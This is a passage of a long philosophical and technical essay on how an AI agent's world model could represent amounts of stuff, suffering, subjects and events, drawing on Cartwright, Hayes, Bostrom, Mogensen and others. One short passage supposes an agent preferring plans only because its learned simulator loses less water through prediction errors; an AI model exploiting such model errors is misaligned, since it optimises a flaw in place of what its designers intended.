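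Counting atoms is not enough to measure diamond. Each carbon atom in graphite has three carbon neighbours rather than four, so a lump of graphite can contain the same atoms as a diamond and no diamond. Arbital's longer entry on the subject describes a hypothetical agent that represents each atom by a token for its type and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The program then counts carbon tokens whose lists contain exactly four carbons. But a token that points to other tokens records relations, which the three-way test does not allow as attributes. If each token gives only its atom's type and position, the program can work out the bonds from the distances. The amount of diamond is then a function of all the tokens together and not a sum over atoms, because each atom's contribution depends on its neighbours.

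The lower level may also turn out to have another level beneath it. Arbital describes hypothetical programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei, and who build an agent that considers only universes of indivisible atoms. When this agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation it can consider is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's webcam shows. The agent then tries to make diamond in the world outside that computer. Real diamonds no longer matter to it because they do not contain the kind of atom its goal specifies.

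A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and gives no formula for it. The step also involves choices. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, and a goal written before anyone knew of neutrons doesn't settle whether it counts as carbon. Arbital adds that the difficulty can arise without new physics. A practical agent would not model an aeroplane atom by atom, and finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds would probably change its model long before a discovery about quarks did.

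So the reduction to atoms gives the right amount but ties the value to the part of the model that science has revised most often. Weighing is less vulnerable to such revisions, because a jeweller's scales gave the same readings before and after the discovery of the nucleus. But even mass is additive only above a certain size. A carbon-12 nucleus, for example, has about 0.8% less mass than its protons and neutrons have separately. Weighing also does not distinguish diamond from glass, so an agent that weighs diamond still needs some way to recognise it.

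### What there is an amount of

Philosophers disagree about what phrases such as "the water in the tub" refer to, and their answers suggest different contents for a world model.

On the most popular view, the phrase refers to a single thing, the sum of all the smaller portions of water in the tub. Helen Cartwright, who developed this view in the 1960s and 1970s, called such things quantities. She distinguished a quantity, which is some particular water, from an amount, which is how much of it there is. Two full glasses can hold the same amount of water, but they can't hold the same quantity. In an example modelled on hers, three lumps of clay on a desk on July 1st may be the same clay as two lumps on a table on July 2nd. A quantity survives however much it is scattered or reshaped, but not if any of it is lost. After a sip, what remains in the glass is not exactly the same water.

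Cartwright's distinction separates two kinds of value. A gardener wants an amount of water, and any water will do. A family that has scattered a grandmother's ashes over a lake cares about a quantity, and the same weight of other ash would mean nothing to them. This value falls under case (c), like the grandmother's ring, because the ash's present properties need not show whose it was. The ashes are harder to track than the ring because they are no longer a single item in one place.

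A designer who adds quantities to an object list must make sure that the same stuff is not counted more than once. If we treat the water in each of the three glasses as indivisible, there are seven quantities, namely the water in each glass, in each pair of glasses and in all three. Their volumes add up to four litres, although there is only one litre of water, because each glass belongs to four of the seven. In general, $n$ indivisible pieces give $2^n - 1$ quantities. The total is right only if the agent adds entries that do not overlap, so it needs to know which entries share parts.

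Other philosophers avoid the extra entries by treating "the gold" like "the lions", a phrase that refers to many things at once and not to a further thing they compose. This is the defender's reduction stated as a theory of language. It works well for silverware and fairly well for water, but it has trouble with fruitcake, which has no clear smallest unit. The grammar doesn't match exactly either. If there are peppercorns in the sauce, there is at least one peppercorn, but if there is wine in the sauce, it makes no sense to say there is at least one wine.

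Henry Laycock (2011), in *Any Sum of Parts which are Water is Water*, argues that stuff is neither one thing nor many. He agrees with Cartwright that a bottle of wine poured into three glasses stays the same wine, however widely it is scattered, but denies that there is therefore a scattered object. If ten fish lie on three plates, the fish are scattered, but nobody supposes that there is an eleventh item with ten parts in three places. The wine on the table is likewise just wine, in different places and varying amounts. He says it is the numbers that literally add up, as when half a litre and half a litre make one litre.

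Laycock rests much of his case on grammar. He argues that "the wine on the table" cannot name a single object, because "wine on the table" is also true of the wine in each glass. But grammar varies between languages, while reality presumably does not. English uses "hair" as a mass noun, for example, while German normally uses a count noun. The encyclopedia entry *Nouns, Mass and Count* concludes from such variation that it is highly questionable whether a single metaphysical distinction underlies the linguistic one.

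Alan Sidelle goes further and holds that the world contains only stuff, which people divide into objects according to their interests. On his view, when someone fells a tree, stuff is rearranged and nothing strictly ceases to exist. A critic can reply that this differs from an ordinary view of objects only in wording. The philosopher W. V. Quine counted the contents of any region of space and time, however oddly shaped, as a physical object, and Sidelle's stuff seems to be the same contents under another name. The difference still matters for an agent, because a program that stores entries for objects works differently from one that stores how much stuff is at each place.

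### Following the liquid or the container

Patrick Hayes, an AI researcher, met the problem when he tried to write down in formal logic what everybody knows about liquids, in *Naive Physics I: Ontology for Liquids* (1985). First-order logic describes individuals and their relations, but liquids do not come in obvious individuals. Of the two natural ways to supply them, the contained-liquid ontology treats whatever liquid fills a container as one object, even if the liquid is constantly replaced. The piece-of-stuff ontology treats a particular body of liquid as one object wherever it goes.

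A tank holds 100 litres of water, with five litres flowing in and five flowing out every minute. In terms of containers, there is one object, the water in the tank, and its volume stays at 100 litres. In terms of pieces, the water is constantly being replaced, and if it mixes well, only about 5% of the original water is left after an hour. The container description is enough for someone who needs water to put out a fire, but not for someone who has spilled poison into the tank and wants to know where the original water went.

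Collins and Forbus (1987) report Hayes's conclusion that neither ontology alone is enough for common-sense reasoning about liquids. They write that the container view makes it easy to reason about the pressure at an opening, but that explaining a thermodynamic cycle, such as a refrigerator's, requires following some of the fluid around the system. They propose a kind of piece called the molecular collection, which is small enough never to split as it flows but large enough to have a temperature and a pressure. Kim (1992) argues that even the two ontologies together leave some motion unexplained, such as the movement of liquid in a U-shaped tube when gas pressure rises at one end.

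Later work in this tradition showed that logic can support a good deal of reasoning about liquids. *Pouring Liquids* (Davis, 2010) gives a first-order theory from which one can prove that liquid will go from one container into another, given only rough information about their shapes and movements. Another approach keeps objects but loosens the definition of an object. *Radically Incomplete Reasoning about Containers* treats a quantity of liquid as an object that can occupy any region of a fixed volume, whereas a rigid object can occupy only regions of its own shape. The quantity therefore has a volume, which is the attribute the litre example needs. But according to the paper, an ontology of objects suits liquids much less well than solids.

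### Particles and fields in learned simulators

Neural networks that learn to predict the motion of fluids have inherited Hayes's choice in a new form. A particle model represents water as thousands of points that move with the flow, each of which stands for a fixed mass. A field model divides space into fixed cells and stores the density and velocity of the fluid in each. Particles resemble pieces of stuff, while cells resemble small containers through which the fluid passes. The amount of water in a region $R$ is

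$$\sum_{i \in R} m_i \quad \text{for particles of mass } m_i, \qquad \int_R \rho \, dV \quad \text{for a field of density } \rho$$

Both are additive over regions that do not overlap, so either format can represent a value about amounts.

A particle model can keep the poisoned water apart from the rest by labelling its particles, while a field model needs an extra field for the concentration of poison. A particle model also keeps the total mass constant, since no particle appears or disappears. A network that updates densities cell by cell can slowly gain or lose water through prediction errors unless its designers prevent this. An agent that valued water might then prefer one plan to another only because its simulator lost less water through these errors when predicting that plan's results.

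The number of particles in a simulation doesn't measure the amount of stuff. A designer can simulate a litre of water with 1,000 particles or with 8,000, and the amount stays the same only if each particle's mass shrinks accordingly. An agent that counted particles would repeat the thimble mistake inside the model, because refining its simulation would seem to give it more water.

*Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (Alvaro Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) made particle models work at scale, using a graph neural network that links each particle to its near neighbours and predicts its acceleration. After training on single time steps, the network could simulate water, sand and sticky materials for thousands of steps, with many more particles than in training. *Neural SPH* (Artur Toshev and colleagues, 2024) showed that particles in such networks tend to clump together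 over long simulations. Adding pressure and viscosity terms from conventional fluid solvers often reduced the error by orders of magnitude. Clumping leaves the mass correct but makes the volume wrong, so the choice of measure matters here too.

*Universal Physics Transformers* (2024), by Benedikt Alkin and colleagues, presents a network that accepts data from particles or grids, compresses it into vectors that correspond to neither, and predicts the future from those vectors. This makes it easier to scale to large simulations. But no vector represents a particular piece of water or place, so an agent that wanted to know the amount of water would first have to decode the vectors into a density and trust the decoder.

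### What infants expect of sand and water

Experiments on infants bear on whether a learner has to begin with objects. *Objects Are Individuals but Stuff Doesn't Count* (Gavin Huntley-Fenner, Susan Carey and Andrea Solimando, 2002) reports tests of eight-month-olds with piles of sand and with solid objects made to look like piles of sand. The infants saw one pile or object on a stage, then a screen hid it and the experimenter added a second behind the screen. When the screen dropped, there were either two or, impossibly, only one. Infants look longer at what they do not expect, and they looked longer at the single object than at two. They showed no such difference with poured sand. The two materials looked alike at rest, so the result suggests that infants of this age keep track of individual things only if the things hold together.

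Susan Hespos and colleagues (2016) found that younger infants, aged five months, know a good deal about stuff. Some infants saw water move in a glass, and others saw a solid that looked like water. Infants expected the water to pass through a grid and the solid to stay on top, and looked longer when the opposite happened. Further experiments found the same for granular materials, which infants encounter less often than water.

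Eight-month-olds failed with sand and five-month-olds succeeded with it, but their tasks were different. Infants in the earlier study had to remember how many piles there were, while those in the later study only had to predict how the material would behave. Knowing that sand runs through a grid does not require counting piles. This fits the view that infants represent stuff without dividing it into units, though failure in one task is weak evidence that an ability is missing. Hespos and other colleagues reported in 2012 that infants also noticed changes in the amount of sand when a poured pile was four times as large or as small as before, while results for a twofold difference were mixed.

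Rips and Hespos (2015) reviewed the infant research and concluded that knowledge of objects and knowledge of substances both have an early origin. Vivian Paulun and colleagues have since added evidence from adult brains, which *A world of things and stuff* (Hespos et al., 2025) describes as the first support from neuroscience for the distinction between things and stuff. Brain activity differed between the two, but not between rigid and squishy objects or between liquids and granular materials. These findings count against the idea that a learner must first have a stock of objects and then work out substances from them, though an engineer need not copy the arrangement.

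## Suffering: counting painful states, counting sufferers, or measuring an amount

English speakers talk about pain both as countable things and as stuff. They have "a pain in the knee", and they want "less pain", as they might want less water. Unlike water, though, pain seems to need somebody who feels it. An agent that wants to reduce suffering could therefore count painful experiences, count the people and animals that have them, or measure how much pain there is.

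These methods differ least when each pain belongs to exactly one subject (a being that has experiences). Suppose Ann has a headache of intensity 4 for three hours, while Ben has a toothache of intensity 6 for one hour and then a burn of intensity 2 for two hours. There are two sufferers and three painful experiences. If the amount of pain is intensity times duration, the total is 12 + 6 + 4 = 22 units.

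A bare count of either kind would be a poor guide to action, since two people with mild headaches would outweigh one person under torture. A sensible count weights each pain by how bad it is. Let $b(e)$ be the badness of a painful experience $e$, and $n(e)$ the number of subjects who feel it. Two ways of adding up are then

$$\text{state counting: } \sum_e b(e) \qquad\qquad \text{subject counting: } \sum_e n(e)\, b(e)$$

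State counting includes each painful mental state once, and subject counting includes it once for every subject who feels it. The terms come from Roelofs and Sebo (2024), who use "Exclusivity" for the assumption that each mental state has one subject. Under Exclusivity, $n(e)$ is always 1, so the two sums are equal. If badness is intensity times duration, both sums also equal the amount of pain. An object list can hold this value because each person's pain is an attribute of that person and the total is a sum over people, which is case (a) of the three-way test.

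### When two subjects feel one pain

Roelofs and Sebo imagine that you and a friend share the sensations of your left hand, and nothing else. One region of neural tissue produces these sensations and connects equally to both brains. When a hammer hits the hand, there is one painful sensation and two people in severe pain. Most people would think this about as bad as two separate people having their hands hit. If severe pain has a badness of 10 and moderate pain a badness of 6, subject counting gives the shared pain 20, while state counting seems to give it only 10. Two unconnected people in moderate pain would have a total of 12, so under state counting they would wrongly get scarce painkillers ahead of the two people in severe pain.

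The closest real case may be Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head. A bridge of tissue between their brains seems to let sensory information pass from one to the other. Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana does not, and Tatiana once tried to scrape it off her own tongue when she wasn't eating any. Perhaps the twins shared one taste experience, which was part of a pleasant whole for Krista and an unpleasant whole for Tatiana. But the bridge might instead have caused a second, matching experience in Tatiana, which would be consistent with Exclusivity. Roelofs and Sebo accept that many apparent cases of sharing, and possibly all, are separate but matching experiences.

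Another case favours state counting. You would still be conscious if you lost any one of your cells, so the rest of your body without that cell seems to be a conscious subject too, as do a vast number of other overlapping parts of you. Someone twenty kilograms heavier has about $2 \times 10^{27}$ more atoms. Each extra atom doubles the number of possible collections of atoms, so the larger person contains about $2^{2 \times 10^{27}}$ times as many collections. Nobody knows what fraction of them would be conscious. Unless that fraction shrinks almost as fast as the number of collections grows, subject counting makes a hammer blow to the larger person's hand vastly worse than the same blow to the smaller person's. State counting avoids this result if the overlapping subjects all share one pain.

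Subjects multiply here much as Cartwright's quantities did, when three glasses of water contained seven quantities. Some philosophers take this surplus of subjects as a reason to reject the assumptions that lead to it. *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism* uses the surplus as evidence against the view that minds are wholly physical.

Roelofs and Sebo try to accommodate both intuitions by counting states but letting the badness of a state depend on the whole mind it belongs to. In the strong version of this view, the sensation in the shared hand has no badness of its own, but it makes your total experience and your friend's total experience unpleasant, which counts as two bad states. In the weak version, the sensation is somewhat bad in itself, but most of the badness lies in reactions that you and your friend don't share, such as fear of another blow. If the sensation has a badness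 of 2 and each person's reactions a badness of 8, the total is 18, close to the 20 for two unconnected people. The overlapping subjects inside one large person share their reactions as well as their sensations, so nearly everything there counts once.

Javier-Castellanos objects that state counting is fetishistic because it treats pains as bad in themselves, when they are bad because they are bad for the beings who feel them. Roelofs and Sebo reply that, on their view, some or all of a pain's badness comes from its effect on a whole mind. This is a good answer where minds overlap slightly, but it is less convincing where they overlap almost completely, because state counting then gives no weight to how many beings a pain is bad for. Suppose two patients each need an extremely painful operation, and surgeons can fuse their minds while it lasts. It is unclear whether this halves the suffering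 or only gives two people the same experience, and Roelofs and Sebo leave the case open.

Olivier Massin's *Suffering Pains* (2019) argues that pain is an episode located in the body, while suffering is an attitude towards something, often a pain, and has no location. One can suffer from a loss or an injustice without pain, and waterboarding causes intense suffering but no pain. If Massin is right, the hammer case also contains two bad things, because two people suffer from one pain in the shared hand. His evidence is how people ordinarily speak, think and feel, and he sets aside how pain and suffering relate to the brain, so his account does not settle how many conscious states the shared neural tissue produces.

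If the badness of a sensation depends on the rest of the mind, a list of mental states does not determine how much suffering there is. Suppose that training can give a person a calm indifference to pain. In one world, Ann has a burning sensation and the indifference, while Ben has neither, and nobody suffers. In another, Ann has the sensation and Ben has the indifference, and Ann suffers. Both worlds contain the same subjects and mental states, and differ only in who has which state. For a list that contains subjects and states separately, this is case (c). A defender of objects can instead list whole minds, each with its overall unpleasantness as an attribute. That works for Ann and Ben, but it requires minds with definite boundaries.

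### Two copies of the same pain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in 2006 whether two brains in exactly the same physical state produce two experiences or one. Duplication is the thesis that there are two, which feel exactly alike. Unification is the thesis that there is one, produced twice. An agent that accepts Unification counts no additional suffering if it makes an exact copy of a mind in agony. It ignores repeated entries on its list, so the value depends on the whole list, as in case (b), whereas Duplication allows a simple sum.

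Bostrom defends Duplication on ethical grounds. It is hard to believe that torturing someone would be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain, in the same state, happened to exist elsewhere. If the universe is infinite, as it may be, random processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. Under Unification, no action could then add a pain or a pleasure to the world. Duplication lets our actions add them, but it does not by itself make an action change the total, because adding one more pain to an infinite amount leaves it infinite. The argument must also assume that an agent should judge an action by the pain it adds.

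His other argument is that Unification would undermine evidence in a universe that contains every possible experience. In such a universe, some observers measure the background radiation left over from the Big Bang at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and a few measure 3.1. If the true value is 2.7, most measurements will show 2.7, so a reading of 2.7 supports that value. But under Unification, each possible experience occurs exactly once, so experiences of reading 2.7 are no more frequent than experiences of reading 3.1, and a reading of 2.7 is no evidence for that value.

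If copying a brain creates a new experience, there should be some point in the copying at which the new experience appears. Bostrom assumes computationalism, the view that a computer running a suitable program would have experiences, and describes a computer with copper wires:

1. A current flows along a wire as the program runs.
2. Someone imagines a plane that divides the wire lengthwise. No current crosses it.
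3. Someone inserts a thin sheet of insulation along the plane.
4. Someone moves the two halves of the wire far apart.

Treating every component this way produces two complete computers running the same program. Imagining a plane cannot create a mind, and by the last step the halves already work independently, so Bostrom concludes that the second stream of experience appears when the insulation goes in. The insulation leaves the actual currents unchanged, but current can no longer cross the plane to get round a blockage in one half, and each half would carry on separately if its input changed.

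On Bostrom's account, the amount of experience, unlike the volume of water, depends on how the parts are separated. Putting a sheet of insulation between the two halves of the wire gives two streams of experience instead of one. The amount of pain therefore adds up across separate minds but not across the parts of one mind, so an agent cannot measure it by adding up matter or electric current.

### From an unreliable computer to 0.85 of a mind

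Bostrom then inserts the insulation around one component at a time. The duplicated part of the circuit grows until it is large enough to produce a fragment of experience by itself. That fragment then exists twice, while the rest of the experience exists once. Each fragment still has a whole number of copies.

Bostrom arrives at fractional amounts of experience by considering computers with unreliable parts. An AND gate should output 1 only if both its inputs are 1. His unreliable version gives the right output with probability 0.99 and the wrong one with probability 0.01. A computer with many such gates will usually go wrong, but on a lucky run every gate happens to give the right output. Bostrom considers a series of lucky runs on computers whose parts are less and less reliable, ending with parts whose output is pure chance. The perfectly reliable computer has the experience, but he holds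 that the last one has none, because it only mimics the program by accident.

He finds it implausible that an infinitesimal loss of reliability at some exact point would switch the whole experience off. The experience also can't disappear piece by piece, because all the parts of the computer are equally unreliable. He therefore suggests that the quantity of experience declines smoothly, so that a machine might produce, say, 0.85 of a mind. Its pain would feel exactly the same as a complete mind's, but there would be less of it, so relieving ten such minds would do less good than relieving nine complete ones.

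The inference from a gradual change in the machine to a gradual change in experience needs more support, because gradual changes can have abrupt effects, as when cooling water freezes at a definite temperature. Bostrom can answer that freezing has a mechanism, whereas on the lucky runs every gate produces the same output and only the probabilities differ. But a critic may then say that the random machine also had the full experience, since everything that actually happened was the same, and that there is no transition to explain. Bostrom's case against this depends on the premise that running a program requires reliable parts.

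Even if there is no sharp cut-off, it doesn't follow that there is a fraction in the middle. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time has no exact moment of becoming bald, but we don't conclude that he is 0.85 of a bald man along the way. It may be indeterminate whether he is bald. Bostrom considers this alternative for minds and replies that fractional numbers could then serve as a more precise replacement for our ordinary concept of a mind. But that replacement needs a scale, and a smooth decline doesn't determine which one to use. A gate that is right 99% of the time might count as 0.98 of a perfect gate, if pure chance (50%) counts as 0. Or the quantity might be the probability of completing a run without an error, which for 1,000 operations is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. Both measures decline smoothly as the gates become less reliable, but here they differ by a factor of more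 than 20,000.

Bostrom adds in a footnote that his view is compatible with a hidden sharp boundary between systems that have some experience and systems that have none. He claims that systems with some experience can have different amounts of it, as sticks can have different lengths. This makes his position more modest, but the argument against a cut-off then supports it much less than it seemed to, since a jump from none to some would be acceptable.

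Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, defend the wider idea that subjects need not come in determinate whole numbers. They consider 7/8 of a subject, 1.34 subjects, and an entity that is indeterminate between one subject and seventeen. They suggest that the whole numbers we are used to may be an accident of how vertebrates are built. An agent that counts subjects can handle a fraction by multiplying a pain by 1.34. But if it must choose between relieving the indeterminate entity and relieving five ordinary people in the same pain, it needs an additional rule to decide.

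### Counting subjects in AI systems

The same difficulty arises in practice with AI. Nobody knows whether any AI system has experiences, but if language models did, it would be unclear how many subjects there were. In a 2026 analysis summarised in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), David Chalmers distinguishes several candidates for the thing a user talks to. It could be the model, which serves many users at once, the hardware, a "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs in one conversation, or a "thread", which is held together by a conversation's memory and context even if the system switches between models midway. If a thousand people were talking to one model at the same time, each in a separate conversation, there would be one subject if the model is the right candidate and a thousand if the virtual instance is.

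Chalmers favours virtual instances when one model is involved and threads when several are. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues for virtual instances in both cases, because a model's internal processing carries much more information from one word to the next than the written transcript contains. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) treats each running instance as a separate subject, but allows that instances that share information might form a larger whole.

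Examining the hardware does not settle the matter by itself, because clusters of processors often interweave the computations for many conversations. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, asks what would become of the minds in this arrangement if each conversation's computation would produce one when run alone. Bostrom's wire suggests that conversations are separate, despite sharing hardware, if changing one would leave the others unaffected. But he designed this test for exact copies, and it requires an agent to know what the machine would do with other inputs. The agent can't learn that from a list of processors and their present contents unless it also has a model of how the machine works.

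### How intense, and for how long

Measuring an amount of pain instead of counting pains moves the problem to the choice of measure. The usual choice multiplies intensity by duration or, if the intensity $i$ changes with time, adds it up over time:

$$A = \int i(t)\, dt$$

*On the Measurability of Pleasure and Pain* (Klocksiem 2009) defends this measure against the objection that different people's feelings cannot be added, just as their body temperatures cannot. Klocksiem replies that although temperatures do not add up, the amount of heat in a room does grow when a second warm body enters, and pain could be like heat. The reply defeats the objection but does not show that pain is like heat. We can confirm that heat adds up because the heat from two bodies can melt one block of ice, but it is hard to think of anything that two people's headaches do together.

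The formula also requires differences in intensity to have sizes. Klocksiem considers the objection that, if one man has two aching teeth and another has five, it makes no sense to ask whether curing one tooth brings more relief to the first man than to the second. He answers with a case in which the dentist leaves each man with one aching tooth. If the second man began with more pain and both ended with the same amount, the second man's relief was greater. This is true, but an ordering from less to more pain is enough to establish it, because the relief from five to one includes the step from two to one. The original question compares the step from two to one with the step from five to four, which an ordering alone cannot settle.

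Trade-offs offer a way round this. If someone finds two hours of a dull ache exactly as bad as one hour of a sharp one, the sharp ache is twice as bad per hour. Strictly, this measures how bad the ache is, not how strong it feels. Some philosophers think that badness grows faster than intensity. If badness were the square of intensity, a minute at intensity 8 followed by a minute at 2 would have a badness of 64 + 4 = 68, against 50 for two minutes at 5, although the average intensity is the same. Here the curve applies to each moment's intensity before summing, whereas for drinking water it applied to the total volume, because intensities at different moments can't be poured together like portions of water.

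Trade-offs also assume that we know how long a pain lasts. A student whose car's steering failed at 60 miles an hour reported that a few seconds seemed like five minutes. Some animals may live through more experience per second than we do. The pied flycatcher, a bird, can see a light flicker at 146 flashes per second, while people see a steady light above about 60 flashes per second. Digital minds might run millions of times faster than brains. If felt duration counts rather than clock time, an hour of pain in such a mind could outweigh all the pain in many human lives.

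In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2023), Andreas Mogensen argues that felt duration does not matter in itself. He first separates it from judged duration. Someone who was in pain for six minutes but believes it was five is no better off for the mistake. He then examines two theories of felt duration. According to one, time seems to slow down in a crisis because thoughts speed up relative to outside events. Mogensen sees no reason why faster thoughts alone should make a pain worse. They might make it more intense, but the formula already counts intensity separately.

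According to the other theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and time feels longer when there are more frames per second. Counting the frames that contain pain would apply state counting to time. Mogensen objects that experience could also be continuous. A continuous mind would have no definite number of frames, infinitely many, or one for each unbroken period of experience. Any of these would make comparisons with minds like ours absurd.

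Frames might still matter indirectly. A mind with finer resolution could feel brief peaks of pain that a coarser one would average out, and those peaks would make the pain worse overall if badness grows faster than intensity. There might also be unnoticed gaps of unconsciousness between frames, which a faster mind would fill with more frames of pain. With frames of $x$ milliseconds and gaps of $y$, filling the gaps completely multiplies the pain by $1 + y/x$. If the frames last 30 milliseconds and the gaps 10, the factor is 4/3, far short of millions. Even then, the pain would be worse because it takes up more clock time.

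The best-known argument on the other side uses simulated minds. In it, engineers record all the neural activity of a woman named Simone and simulate her whole life twice, once over decades and once in an hour. Both runs contain the same experiences in the same order, and nobody could tell them apart from the inside, so it seems that neither life contains more suffering. Mogensen replies that whether the lives can be told apart depends on which moments one compares. Compared by the clock, they differ at nearly every moment. Comparing them by felt time assumes the conclusion. If any matching of moments will do, then one second of unvarying pain in a mind with almost no memory matches two seconds of it, by pairing each moment $t$ with $2t$, even though two seconds of pain are surely worse than one.

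Counting the steps of the underlying computation would fit both intuitions. On the same machine, two seconds of unvarying pain take twice as many steps as one second, while the two simulations of Simone take the same number. Mogensen allows that perhaps neither kind of duration matters in itself and both are signs of some deeper property. But he resists the inference from "the same computation" to "the same welfare", because abstract models of computation leave out time, and experience takes time. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Mind and Value* lists the choice of measure among its unsolved questions, along with whether the intensity of pain is a single dimension.

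### Why the sufferer might be the unit

So far, the people who suffer have mattered only as the places where pain occurs. John Rawls argues in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that this is a mistake about morality. It is reasonable for one person to accept a painful treatment now in return for a longer life, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. Utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare, extends this reasoning from one life to a whole society, and so ignores what is known as the separateness of persons. Robert Nozick adds in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that when one person suffers for the good of others, no larger being is compensated.

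John Taurek goes further in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), arguing that we should not add up pains across people at all, because many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine. An agent could follow him by keeping a separate total for each person and never combining them. As far as suffering is concerned, it would then have no reason to save five people from a terrible pain rather than one other person from the same pain, which most people find very hard to accept.

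Nobody feels the combined pain of several people, but this is also a weaker reason for treating them as separate than it looks. Mogensen points out that a person's immediate awareness probably covers less than a second at a time, so nobody feels a whole hour of pain either. If unfelt totals are meaningless, an hour of pain is no worse than a minute of it. The better reason for treating people as separate is that Ann's relief tomorrow can make up for her pain today but not for Ben's.

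The objection that totals turn people into containers goes further. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Tom Regan argues that utilitarians treat an individual like a cup of sweet and bitter liquids, in which only the liquids have value. An agent that minimises the amount of suffering in the world gives the same score to curing a patient in pain and to killing her painlessly, because both bring her suffering to zero. Adding happiness to the calculation helps only a little, since the agent could make up for her death by creating somebody else who is equally happy.

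In *Value Receptacles* (2015), Richard Yetter Chappell defends totals by arguing that utilitarians can value each person's welfare separately, for that person's sake, and still weigh it against other people's. When the patient dies and a new person replaces her, something of value is lost that the new person does not restore, even if the gain is just as large. This answers the charge that people are worth no more than cups, but the total is unchanged, and the agent would still be willing to make the exchange.

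If only the total matters, an agent can forget who was in pain once it has added up the pains. If sufferers matter separately, its world model needs a lasting entry for each one, so that the agent can tell curing the patient from replacing her and knows whom to compensate. This is the best case for an object list in the debate about suffering, but it depends on being able to say where one sufferer ends and another begins. Roelofs and Sebo argue that two people could share a mental state without overlapping as persons, so the model would keep separate entries for the friends with the shared hand. It would need some other way to decide how many entries to keep for two patients whose minds surgeons have fused, or for a computer with half of its insulation in place.

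## Events and histories: values about what happens rather than what exists

To know whom to compensate for a past pain, an agent has to know what happened, and it may not be able to work that out from the objects that exist today. The same is true of whether a promise was kept. Suppose Dan borrows Clara's bicycle on Monday and promises to put it back in her shed by Friday night. In one history, he rides it there on Thursday. In another, he abandons it at a railway station, and a neighbour who recognises it wheels it to the shed on Friday. On Saturday, the bicycle is in the shed with the same scratches either way, and Dan and Clara are in their own homes. The two worlds have the same object list, but Dan kept his promise only in the first. For anyone who cares about promises in themselves, this is case (c) of the three-way test.

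A defender of object lists can reply that the worlds do differ, because Dan remembers what he did. If the laws of physics also determine the past from the present, as those of classical mechanics do, a perfect list of every particle's position and velocity would determine the whole history. The value would then fall under case (b). But no agent will ever have such a list, and traces such as Dan's memory are not what matters, since he would still have broken his promise if he forgot the episode.

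Another reply is that the past matters only as evidence about the present. Clara wants to know whether she can lend Dan something again, and his unreliability is a fact about him now. This explains much of why people care about promises, but not why many people would feel bound by a promise to a dying friend that nobody else heard, since breaking it would disappoint no one and damage no reputation.

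The defender can also keep a separate object list for every moment. The two histories then have different lists, because the bicycle was in different places on Thursday. Some philosophers think of objects as extended in time as well as in space, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) reports that Nelson Goodman called an object a "monotonous" event. The reply is good, but it makes the value depend on how the entries change from one list to the next. The agent also has to find the promise among all those positions and sounds. Dan makes a promise when he says "I'll bring it back by Friday" to Clara, but not when he says the same words on stage.

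### Two accounts of what an event is

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that ordinary sentences commit us to events. "Dan returned the bicycle on Thursday" implies "Dan returned the bicycle". If the longer sentence states a relation between Dan, the bicycle and Thursday, while the shorter one states a different relation between Dan and the bicycle, logic alone does not explain why one follows from the other. Davidson read the longer sentence as a statement that an event occurred:

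$$\exists e\,[\text{Returning}(e) \wedge \text{By}(e, \text{Dan}) \wedge \text{Of}(e, \text{bicycle}) \wedge \text{On}(e, \text{Thursday})]$$

The shorter sentence is the same formula without its last part, so it follows directly from the longer one. On this account, an event is a particular thing, like a bicycle, and the same event can have many descriptions.

Not everyone accepts that the argument shows events are real. Peter Geach held that "Anita's walk was pleasant" only means that Anita walked pleasantly, which mentions no walk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that such arguments leave the question open, because anyone who can translate event talk into other talk can also translate it back. For designing a world model, the format matters more than whether events are real. Davidson's format gives each event its own entry, to which the agent can attach any number of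 details.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim defined an event as an object's having a property at a time, written $(x, P, t)$, or several objects' standing in a relation at a time. Dan's being at the station at noon on Thursday is an event of the first kind. A model that already stores objects and their attributes at each moment therefore contains many of Kim's events without any new kind of entry. But a promise involves both the person who makes it and the person who receives it. Kim's account treats a promise between Dan and Clara as a relation, which a list of objects and their own attributes does not include.

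The accounts also differ on how many events there are. For Kim, a different property makes a different event, so Caesar's death and Caesar's violent death are two events. An agent that added up the badness of all events in Kim's sense would count the death, the violent death and the violent death in Rome separately. It would overcount, as an agent does when it adds up overlapping quantities of water. Kim's account can avoid this if "dying" and "dying violently" are two descriptions of one property, the second more precise.

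Davidson at first proposed that events are the same if they have the same causes and effects. This makes Brutus's stabbing of Caesar and his killing of Caesar one event, and it separates a metal ball's spinning from its heating up at the same time. But causes and effects are themselves events, so the rule assumes we can already tell events apart. Davidson gave it up and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, joined Quine in identifying events by their location in space and time. The spinning and the heating then become one event. Suppose Dan had also promised Clara's brother to return the same bicycle. His one ride to the shed would keep both promises, but an agent that counted events by place and time would find only one thing to value.

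On Davidson's account, events are individuals and can be counted, so they could be added to the list of objects, but they have a different form from the objects in slots. A bicycle has a fairly sharp outline in space, moves about, and is wholly present whenever it exists. A wedding has a fairly sharp beginning and end but a vague outline in space, and only part of it is happening at any moment. Its entry needs a start, an end and a list of participants, which refers to other entries.

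### Counting events and measuring processes

Some of what happens is hard to count. Philosophers distinguish activities, such as walking uphill, from accomplishments, such as climbing a mountain. Any part of a walk uphill, down to a certain length, is also walking uphill, but half a climb to the summit is not a climb to the summit. Verbs show the same difference. If Anita is walking uphill, she has already walked uphill, but if she is climbing the mountain, she has not yet climbed it.

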